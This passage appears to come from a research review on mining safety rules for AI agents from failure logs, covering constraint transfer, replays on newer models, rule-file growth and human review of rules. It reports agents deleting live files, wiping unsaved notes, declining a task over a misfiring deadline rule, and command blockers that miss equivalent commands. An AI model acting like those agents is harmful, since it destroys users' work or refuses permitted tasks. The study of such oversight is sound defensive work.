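The best policies are the same in both cases because the two constraints allow exactly the same policies. The failure set is part of the tube, so a driver who avoids the tube also avoids the tree. Any driver who enters the tube will hit the tree, so a driver who never hits it never enters the tube. Safe demonstrations therefore look the same whether the expert's rule was "don't hit the tree" or "don't get within 25 metres of it at this speed".

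Qadri and colleagues also prove that an idealised learner returns the tube. It compares the states the expert visits with those an unrestricted driver would visit, and marks a state as unsafe if the expert never goes there. The proof assumes that the expert visits every state outside the tube at least occasionally. With too few demonstrations to cover those states, the learner may also mark safe states as unsafe.

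The test used two simulated cars, a round obstacle and about 200 demonstrations with varied starting points and destinations. Both cars had a basic forward speed of 0.6 and faced disturbances, such as wind, of up to 0.6 along each axis. The agile car could change its speed by up to 1.5, so when facing the obstacle it could back away at 0.9, just faster than the disturbances could push it forward (about 0.85). The other car could change its speed by only 0.7, so it could back away at no more than 0.1, and its tube was larger.

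The researchers calculated the true tubes separately, and the learned constraints resembled them for both cars. The agile car's tube nearly matched the obstacle, so someone who tested only that car could easily conclude that the program had learned the obstacle. According to the paper, earlier research often used agile systems, which hid the difference.

### Moving a constraint to another car

A constraint learned from the car with weak brakes is too broad for the car with strong brakes. At 20 metres per second, it forbids being 40 metres from the tree, although the car with strong brakes could stop in time.

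In the other direction, the result depends on how the second car uses the constraint. A planner that looks ahead and has the right figures for the weak brakes will start braking 50 metres away, because it would otherwise break the 25-metre rule later. But software that checks only the current state will intervene at 25 metres, when the car can no longer stop in time.

Qadri and colleagues consider only planners that look ahead. For these planners, a constraint from a moderately agile car seems not to make a less agile one too cautious, although they state that it would. They assume that every state in the first car's tube is also in the second car's. A safe route for the second car stays out of its own tube, so it also stays out of the first car's, and the borrowed constraint rules out no safe routes.

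### What follows for learning from failures

The lemma applies to safe demonstrations by an expert who pursues a known reward as well as possible. It does not show that a rule mined from an agent's failures will describe a backward reachable tube rather than an incidental feature.

A record of a failure also shows the harm itself, which safe driving cannot show. If people mark the moment when the car hits the tree, a learner can separate the failure set from the states that led up to it. Labeling only the whole trace doesn't help because, leaving aside lucky escapes, every complete trace that enters the tube also ends in the failure set. A constraint against entering the tube and a constraint against entering the failure set therefore classify every trace the same way, and more crashes by the same car would not change this.

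Even when a developer can separate the two sets, blocking a failure requires a rule about the tube. A rule against losing live files applies on any computer, but in the September deletion it would have taken effect too late, after the agent had launched its cleanup script. If the developer later added automatic snapshots that could restore every file, launching the same script would no longer make permanent loss unavoidable, and a rule against launching such scripts could cause many false alarms.

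A change can also make a rule too narrow. Suppose an agent works on computers with a recycle bin, and its only recorded failures involve emptying the bin. The mined rule might be "never empty the recycle bin". On a server where deletion is immediate and permanent, the agent could delete everything without breaking this rule.

Qadri and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to learn constraints from features that do not depend on how a particular system moves. For an agent, this could mean using "the file can be restored" instead of "the agent emptied the bin", with software checking this separately on each computer. The other is to learn constraints from several systems and keep only the states that all of them forbid, which should approximate the failure set. A developer would then still have to work out how early to intervene on each new system.

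### When learned constraints do transfer

Other research is more encouraging, especially when the learner has information about how the system works. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) describes a program that is given a vehicle's dynamics and the score the expert is trying to optimize. The program generates routes that the vehicle could have followed and that score better than the expert's. The expert's route scores close to the best safe one, so a route that scores sufficiently better must break the constraint somewhere. If demonstrations show that every part of this route except one is safe, the remaining part must be unsafe. The states the program identifies are guaranteed to be unsafe, but it can miss others.

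The dynamics can be learned rather than supplied by an engineer. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) learns them from the same safe demonstrations as the constraint, and analyses how errors in the learned dynamics distort the constraint.

Whether a constraint still works in a new environment also depends on its form. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares forbidding a state outright with subtracting a penalty for entering it. Suppose an unsafe route earns 2 points and a safe one earns 1. A penalty of 1.5 on the unsafe route makes the safe one better. In a new environment where the routes earn 2.5 and 0.5, the same penalty leaves the unsafe route with 1 point, so the agent takes it. An outright ban works in both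 environments. A written instruction that a language model weighs against its task may behave more like the penalty, while software that blocks the action works like the ban.

Yue and colleagues prove that a learned ban prevents an action in the new environment if, in both environments, the action is forbidden and would earn more than the expert's behaviour. The second condition matters because an expert would avoid a useless action whether or not it was forbidden. If disabling a backup never helped an agent finish its old tasks, good demonstrations contain little evidence that it was forbidden. But disabling the backup might help on a new computer with a full disk.

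One paper tested learned bans and learned penalties on four small grids. The forbidden squares stayed in place, but the chance of a random move rose from 5% to 10% and the reward for reaching the goal increased. The penalties led to unsafe routes, while the bans prevented violations and still let the agent earn as much reward as the expert. The paper guarantees good performance only if the old and new environments have similar dynamics. If they don't, a ban can still keep the agent safe, but by forbidding far too much.

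*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (Jang, Song and Park, 2023) reduced this problem by separating the task from the constraint. It used 32 demonstrations of a simulated robot carrying a bar on a tray without letting it tilt more than 15 degrees. The robot then practised with new objects under the learned constraint. It succeeded in up to 89.1% of trials, and the method beat the next best one by up to 72 percentage points. The other methods had mixed details of the original task into their constraints. This task suited transfer particularly well because the tilt limit applies to any object, however it slides or tips. A real robot arm also carried a T-shaped object after demonstrations with a bar.

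Constraints about sequences can transfer too. *ILCL* (2025) learned temporal-logic formulas from demonstrations and tested them in new environments. The formulas differed in form from the true ones, but the average violation rate was only 7.8%. All these methods rely on good demonstrations and a clear measure of success, which a log of agent failures does not provide.

### Replaying old failures on a newer model

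The agent itself can also change in a way that makes a rule unnecessary. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recorded 118 failures of the agents that maintained his personal files on job applications, language study and administrative deadlines. He recorded almost all of them over six weeks in autumn 2026. Stale documentation was the largest category, with 48 failures, though he found 35 of these on a single day of auditing. Only six failures were destructive or risky actions.

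He then chose five failures to replay. For each, he made one copy of the files as they stood just before the fix and another with only that fix added. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted the original task three times in each copy.

| Past failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving an old count in the documentation after adding an instruction file | Automatic check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
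| Quoting a decision that a later one had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Using a forbidden dash in a cover letter | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wiping unsaved notes with a reset command | Software that blocks the command | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Greatly overestimating how long a task would take | Written rule | Task declined | Task declined |

In the four tasks that the agent completed, the only failure that returned when its fix was missing was the outdated file count in the documentation. The count becomes outdated because the files keep changing, and a better model does not prevent that. Comparing the documented count with the actual number of files therefore remains useful whichever model does the work.

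The results are weak evidence that the other fixes are obsolete. They come from one user's files, and a failure that happens in 63% of runs would still have a 5% chance of never appearing in three runs. The original failures also involved different models and a different tool, so the reconstructed tasks may have lacked whatever triggered those failures.

Two of the scenarios never tested the fix. In the cover-letter task, both copies included a written ban on the dash, and the agent never wrote a dash for the check to catch. In the reset task, the agent never tried the dangerous command. Only the task about the reversed decision removed a written rule and reached the situation it was meant for.

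Another rule told the agent to put off inessential work when a deadline was close. This rule misfired in the fifth task because the surroundings had changed. The files came from an earlier date, but the agent read the current date from the computer's clock. Old deadlines therefore looked imminent, and the agent declined the task in all six runs.

Results from older models give slightly more support to the idea that the agent had improved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5 used the forbidden dash in 2 of 12 letters, while Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash used it in none of 12. The check caught one of the two before the agent could save the letter, and the other came from a copy of the agent that ran without the check. The written rule about time estimates made no difference to Sonnet 4.5, which overestimated in two of three runs with the rule and two of three without it.

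### Why old rules stay

Developers rarely remove rules that have become unnecessary. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's system, the rules grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days. He limited the size of the main rule file, but rules moved into other files. A manual clean-up then cut the total to 11,877 words, but three weeks later it had grown to 15,122.

Old rules also keep causing false alarms. One program in his system searched each command for forbidden text before the agent could run it. It blocked a harmless edit to the documentation because the edit command quoted a forbidden command, and the same false alarm happened again weeks later. The program also missed some commands that had the same effect as forbidden ones.

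*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions for coding agents in 1,867 software projects. The average instruction file more than tripled in length over its lifetime, a 226% increase. People were less likely to delete an instruction the longer it had been in the file. About two thirds of the deletions happened when someone rewrote most of a file at once, and the files then started growing again.

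Chakrabarti argues that people keep old instructions because they have forgotten why they added them. Without knowing the reason, a developer has to test whether the agent still works without the instruction. Testing each instruction separately isn't enough, because two may prevent the same error, in which case the developer can remove either one but not both. A set of n instructions has 2ⁿ combinations, which is over a trillion for n = 40.

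Recording the reason for each rule makes pruning much easier. In an experiment on writing tasks, AI systems repeatedly revised a set of instructions in response to errors. After 51 rounds, the sets without recorded reasons were 211.3% larger than the reference set, while those with reasons were 1.4% larger. Both kinds met 44% of the hidden requirements. These mostly concerned format and wording, so the experiment doesn't show that safety rules would be as easy to prune. Still, mined rules have an advantage because they come from specific failures. The rules in *AgentGuard*, for instance, keep links to their supporting evidence.

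Hassanzadeh Aliabadi proposes recording which model made each rule necessary and replaying the original task without the rule after every upgrade. His 30 replays took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. For a dangerous failure, three runs without a recurrence would be far too few. It would take about 300 to show with 95% confidence that the failure happens in less than 1% of runs. At the same price, that would cost roughly $35 per rule. All 300 runs would still repeat one recorded situation, and the rule might prevent harm in others. Removing a written rule on this evidence is more reasonable when separate software still blocks the worst actions.

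### Did the rules prevent the errors?

*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty, 2026), a report by two Microsoft employees, is much more favourable to accumulated rules. They turned reviewers' corrections and other discovered errors into written rules for coding agents. Over four weeks, they tracked nine kinds of error, such as leaving a new network connection off a security list. None recurred in 74 "session-exposures" after the relevant rule was in place.

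That number makes the evidence look larger than it is. There were only 11 working sessions, and a rule's exposures are all the sessions after the one in which it was added, so a rule from the first session has ten. The count therefore includes sessions in which the agent may have had no chance to make the error. Only four of the 11 sessions were mainly about writing new code.

It is also unclear how often the errors would have happened without the rules. If each error had a 2% chance of recurring in any later session, and the exposures were independent, there would be a 22% chance of seeing no recurrences in 74 exposures even if the rules did nothing. Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty acknowledge that they had no control group and do not present the result as proof that the rules prevented the errors.

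In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's records, by contrast, the same kind of failure recurred after a fix in 39 cases and was absent for at least a week in only eight. The outcomes of the other 71 were unknown. The two sets of figures are hard to compare because he used broader categories and nearly half of his fixes corrected a document without adding a rule or check.

To find out whether rules prevent errors, Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty propose giving the same tasks to one agent with the rules and another without them. The tasks would have to be ones where the agent without rules sometimes makes those errors. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* describes a useful third condition, a neutral file as long as the rules file. But the agents in that experiment introduced none of the bugs it checked for under any condition, so the experiment could not have shown that the rules prevent them.

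Even a successful comparison of this kind would only show that the whole set of rules helps. To measure one rule's effect, researchers would have to remove only that rule, then run both versions on the old model and the new one. If the error disappears on the new model even without the rule, the upgrade fixed it. If a rule reduces an error from 20% of runs to 5%, detecting the drop with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level takes about 75 runs of each version on each model, or 300 in total.

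## How can a mined rule be checked against what people want before it is used?

Measuring a rule's effect on a working agent can take hundreds of runs, and a bad rule can do damage in the meantime. Developers can find some mistakes earlier and with less effort. Software engineers have built programs that try to refute mined rules, and a few researchers have designed ways to collect people's judgments on carefully chosen traces.

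### Searching for a run that breaks the rule

The most direct way to refute a mined rule is to find an acceptable run that breaks it. Kang and Lo (2020), in *Adversarial Specification Mining*, automated this search for Java classes. Their tool, DICE, mines rules about pairs of events, such as ¬a W b ("a never happens before b"). It then uses a test generator to try to produce a test that breaks each rule.

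The generator starts with random tests, keeps the ones closest to a goal, changes them slightly and repeats. For most kinds of rule, a trace has a distance of 0 if it breaks the rule, 0.33 if it follows the rule, 0.66 if it contains just one of the rule's two events, and 1 if it contains neither. Following the rule counts as progress because such a trace is often one small change away from breaking it. Suppose the rule is that a container never reports having contents before the program has called "push" to add an item. A test that calls "push" and then gets this report follows the rule. Replacing "push" with "push all", which adds several items at once, breaks it.

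For three classes, experts had already labeled every possible rule of these kinds, 133 as true and 1,865 as false. DICE found tests that broke 1,740 of the false rules (93%), compared with 1,308 (70%) for the test generator without Kang and Lo's changes. The other 125 false rules survived, so even if DICE kept every true rule, almost half of the surviving rules were false. A miner would have discarded many of the false rules before the search began, so this share might be lower in practice.

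DICE treats the runs it generates as correct use. This is often reasonable for a Java container, but an agent can do many things that nobody wants. If the mined rule were "no deletion before asking for confirmation", DICE's search would soon produce a run in which the agent deletes files without asking. That run would be useful to show a person as an example of what the rule forbids, but it isn't evidence against the rule.

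### Breaking the rule on purpose

Gabel and Su (2012), in *Testing Mined Specifications*, tested whether a program must follow a mined rule to work. If the rule is that *a* must happen before *b*, their tool delays *a* until after *b*, changes as little else as possible, and runs the program's tests. If the tests still pass, the tool rejects the rule.

For example, one program always set a file's "archive" attribute before its "symbolic link" attribute. Reversing the order made no difference, so the tool rejected the rule that "archive" must be set first. In a search program, saving changes to an index after closing it caused no immediate error, but it corrupted the index and made the tests fail. The tool therefore kept the rule that changes must be saved before the index is closed.

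The researchers tried this on 7,848 rules mined from widely used Java programs.

| Result of trying to break the rule | Rules | Tool's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The tests still passed. | 4,303 | Probably false |
| The program crashed before the tool had broken the rule. | 1,845 | Probably false |
| The tool found no way to break the rule. | 963 | Probably false or unimportant |
| The program crashed or failed its tests once the tool broke the rule. | 737 | Probably true |

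The evidence is strongest for rejecting the 4,303 rules in the first row. Gabel and Su inspected 25 of them and agreed with every rejection, though this result is compatible with an error rate of up to 11%. They acknowledge that the 1,845 rejections in the second row are much less certain, because a program that crashes when one step is delayed may well depend on that step.

A serious problem with this method is that it can reject safety rules people want. Suppose a rule requires an agent to ask for confirmation before deleting files, and the tool tests the rule by delaying the request until after the deletion. If the simulated user always agrees, the result is the same and the tests pass, so the tool rejects the rule. Asking first matters only when the user would have refused. A test with a user who refuses could expose the problem, but only if someone has specified that the files must still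 exist after a refusal. The developer therefore has to supply part of the judgment that the mined rule was supposed to capture.

### Shuffling the log

A mined rule about the order of events may hold in most runs by coincidence. Suppose in 95% of its safe runs, an agent lists some files before it deletes anything. If each run contains 20 listings and one deletion, a listing would come first in 20 out of 21 runs (95%) even if the order were random.

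Kekatos, Bruto da Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Mine Locally, Verify Globally*, use a "shuffle gap" to measure how much the order of events contributes to a rule's score. They keep the recorded times fixed and randomly reassign the events to them, then subtract the rule's average score on the shuffled data from its score on the real data. A gap near zero means that the order contributes little.

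The data contain 757,932 internet packets recorded by 21 receivers. A typical rule is that a packet of one type always has a packet of another type in the four seconds before it, and the rule's score is the share of packets for which this is true. One rule scored over 99%, but shuffling the packets changed its score by only 0.3 points, so it would have scored about as well on packets in random order. Another rule scored 84 points higher on the shuffled data than on the real data.

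The researchers warn against discarding a rule just because its gap is near zero. The rule that scored over 99% had almost no room to improve, but a version that looked only at single packets scored 78 points lower, so software that checks the rule still has to remember earlier packets.

Merging logs can also raise a rule's score by coincidence. One of the rules scored between 3% and 22% at each receiver, but 92% when the researchers merged the recordings without adjusting the clocks, which had all started at zero. A packet recorded on one continent could then satisfy the rule for a packet recorded on another. A developer who merges logs from several agents could easily make the same mistake.

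Shuffling the events within each run doesn't expose habits or incidental features that are present throughout the run, such as the use of Windows. If an agent always opens a configuration file before deleting anything, the order isn't a coincidence, but it isn't necessarily a requirement. Daikon's false invariants about array length similarly reflected a real pattern in the tests that nobody required.

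A program can pass its tests and still do something its users would object to, and an agent can produce a run that nobody would accept. None of these automatic methods can determine what people would accept, so at some point the developer has to ask them.

### Asking people to judge one trace at a time

People can judge only a limited number of traces, so the choice of traces matters. Roy and Huang's program has people label traces on which two formulas disagree. It keeps a list of all formulas up to a certain size that fit the labels so far, takes one of the smallest as its current guess, and compares it with alternatives from the list. Each new label eliminates one of the two formulas, along with every other formula on the list that contradicts the label. If the two formulas agree on every possible trace, the program drops the alternative without requesting a label.

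Suppose a round of checking for the September deletion starts with two candidate rules: "never delete anything outside the task's folder" and "no deletion before a backup". Only the first rule forbids a run in which the agent backs up an old log file from a shared folder and then deletes the original. If the person responsible finds this run acceptable, the developer discards the first rule. If that person objects, the developer discards the second.

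The remaining rule may still be wrong. If there is no rival left that forbids, for example, backing up one folder and deleting another, the program's questions need not cover that case. Roy and Huang prove that their program finds the right formula if it compares all the rivals and the right formula is among them. In their experiments it always was, because they set the maximum formula size one unit above the right formula's size.

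Whether people accept a trace may also depend on details it leaves out. The program generates sequences of predicates, such as "backup" followed by "delete outside the folder", which don't specify whose file it was or whether the user had asked the agent to delete it. Someone has to add details like these to turn the sequence into a realistic case, and their choices may decide the answer. A developer could show people several versions of the same sequence with different details. If people accept some versions and reject others, the log probably lacks a predicate that matters.

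In the experiments, the simulated teacher always labeled traces correctly. Real people make mistakes, and a single wrong label permanently removes the right formula from the list. If a person independently mislabeled 5% of traces, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 labels would be 64%. A majority vote of three such people on each trace would reduce this to about 14%, but it would not help if all three misunderstood a case the same way.

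Limiting the questions to runs that can happen reduces the number of labels needed. After the initial ten traces, the program needed an average of 6.2 more labels when it could use any sequence of events, but only 2.5 in simulated environments that restricted what could happen. But the program then treats two formulas as the same if they differ only on impossible runs. That difference could matter if the developer later moves the agent to a computer where those runs are possible.

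### Adding an explanation

A label does not record why a run was wrong, but a person can often explain it. Roy and Huang's program can ask the teacher whether, for example, something required is missing or events happened in the wrong order. In one case, a robot had to deliver each object before picking up another. When given the hint that a delivery should follow each pickup, the program needed 16 labels instead of 20. Across the experiments, correct hints reduced the number of labels by up to 16%.

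Explanations can be wrong too, so it matters how the program uses them. Incorrect hints never stopped it from finding the right formula when they only changed the order in which it compared formulas, but they could make it miss the right formula when it used them to exclude formulas.

*Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations* (Gupta, Komp and colleagues, 2024) gives explanations a larger role. The user gives a tool called Janaka acceptable traces and an English description of the rule. A language model proposes five formulas, and Janaka scores how well each fits the traces. If none scores high enough, Janaka replaces random parts of the best formulas with blanks, and a solver fills in the blanks to improve the fit.

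The researchers tested Janaka on 17 rules and judged that the final formula expressed the intended meaning well enough in 16 cases. The solver improved the language model's formula in 12 cases. Without the explanation, the language model struggled to produce anything useful from the traces. The solver also found nothing useful in the time allowed when it had only the traces and no starting formula from the language model.

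These results show that a good explanation can help a lot, but the explanations were unusually complete. The researchers started with the correct formula, wrote a scenario that matched it and told the language model which events the symbols stood for. A user who has just lost files is more likely to write "it shouldn't have deleted those", which would fit many rules. The researchers also used ChatGPT 4.0, and a current model could probably infer more from traces alone.

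A better fit to the traces did not always bring a formula closer to the intended meaning. In one scenario, a home security system had to respond to an opened door or window by checking for motion until it detected an intruder, then eventually sound an alarm. With one of Janaka's two scoring methods, the solver raised the formula's fit from 1.72 to 4.97 and made it true of every trace, but the researchers' grade for meaning fell from 3.75 to 2.50 out of 5. The new formula allowed the system to put off checking for motion. With the other scoring method, the final formula received full marks, so the result depended on a technical choice that a user would have no obvious way to make.

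### Can people spot a wrong rule by reading it?

A developer could ask experts to read the mined rules. Ma and colleagues asked 10 practitioners to compare AutoSpec's rules with a language model's decisions. On a scale from 1 to 5, the practitioners rated the rules 4.97 on average for interpretability, compared with 3.45 for the language model. They also rated the rules higher for trust (4.80 against 2.77) and for how easy they were to modify (4.83 against 2.73).

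However, the practitioners saw each trace together with its correct label and the explanation for the decision. They rated the explanations but did not have to spot a wrong rule. People can find a rule clear and still overlook what it blocks or allows.

In an example from the *AutoSpec* paper, a rule blocks destructive commands, and AutoSpec adds an exception for temporary files. The rule misses deletions made with a particular Python function, so AutoSpec adds a second rule that blocks every use of that function. Each part looks sensible, but the second rule has no exception for temporary files. An agent that uses the function to delete a temporary folder therefore triggers the kind of false alarm that the exception was meant to prevent.

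Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether people can find wrong rules. They showed 62 people rules in signal temporal logic for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. Participants had to decide whether the rules guaranteed a win, allowed a losing plan, or were impossible to follow. They first received instructions and practice questions, and they earned extra money for correct answers.

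On average, participants answered 45% of the questions correctly. Half of the rules were valid, so approving every rule would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to approve, which helped them with the valid rules, but they were wrong more often than right about rules that allowed the team to lose. The researchers suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan without considering all the plans the rule allowed. A reviewer could make the same mistake by approving a safety rule after checking only that it blocks the recorded failure.

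Replacing the symbols with English words did not measurably improve accuracy, though participants preferred the words. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. High trust ratings are therefore weak evidence that reviewers understand a rule.

The English versions were close translations of the formulas, so the results may not fully apply to rules that a language model writes in ordinary prose. Those rules may be easier to read, but reviewers still have to work out everything a rule allows, which was the hard part of the game.

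People do better when they judge a single trace. Greenman and colleagues asked students and researchers who knew LTL whether particular traces satisfied a formula, and Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers. Most answers were correct, but when the trace broke the formula, one of the three groups was not right significantly more often than wrong. The task was also easier because it had only two possible answers. Even these trained participants sometimes misunderstood "eventually" and "until". *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), which reported these experiments, proposes asking people to write both correct traces and near misses for a formula to find out what they think it means.

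Developers can show reviewers a few runs that a mined rule allows and a few that it blocks, and ask them which runs should be allowed before showing them the formula. They can also mix in some rules they know to be wrong. If the reviewers approve these as well, their approval of the mined rules is little evidence that those rules match what people want.

### A test before deployment

Before testing a mined rule, such as one against deleting files without confirmation, a developer should settle its exact form and predicates and decide how many misses and false alarms are acceptable. The people who label the test traces should not know how the rule classifies them.

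In the first test, which uses near misses, the developer changes recorded failures one detail at a time. Some changes should make the run acceptable, such as having the user confirm a deletion. Others should make no difference, such as running the agent on Linux instead of Windows. The rule passes if its decision changes exactly when people's judgments change.

Next, the developer tests the rule on a kind of failure it wasn't mined from. This requires sorting the recorded failures by how the harm happened and leaving at least one whole category out of the mining. If the rule came from deletions, the test could include files that the agent overwrote, or moved to a temporary folder that the computer later emptied. The developer has to decide in advance which categories the rule should cover, since a rule about lost files can't be expected to prevent a leaked password. If the rule catches all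 29 failures in a random sample from a category, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses less than 10% of failures in that category.

How often random rules pass these tests shows how demanding the tests are. In the earlier example with five features, 31 simple rules would have blocked the recorded failure. The table shows how many of them handle three further traces correctly if people want to forbid only unconfirmed deletions.

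| Test trace | Correct decision | Rules that get it right |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded failure, but with the user's confirmation | Allow | 16 of 31 |
| The recorded failure, but the agent only reads the files | Allow | 16 of 31 |
| An unconfirmed deletion inside the workspace, with a single command, in the afternoon | Block | 3 of 31 |
| All three traces | | 1 of 31 |

A rule picked at random from the 31 has about a 26% chance of passing both near misses, so passing them is only modest evidence that a mined rule is right. Passing all three tests is much stronger evidence. With more complicated rules, the developer can draw a few hundred random ones that fit the recorded traces and run them through the same tests. If many do as well as the mined rule, the tests are too easy or the mining has added little. For written advice that an agent reads, a suitable control is a file of unrelated rules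 about as long as the advice.

Finally, the developer measures false alarms on ordinary work. Software can check a random sample of everyday runs and record what the rule would have blocked, without blocking anything. People then judge whether each recorded action should have been blocked. Even 300 runs without a false alarm would show only that the rate is probably below 1%. At 1,000 runs a day, that could still mean up to ten unnecessary interruptions daily.

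Checking rules silently doesn't show how the agent will react when software blocks it. The agent may abandon the rest of the task, as the one in the *AgentGuard* experiments often did. The developer should therefore also try the rule on a small share of real tasks and measure how much of the work the agent completes. If any of these tests leads the developer to change the rule, the new version should be tested on fresh traces, because the ones that exposed the problem are now part of the learning data.
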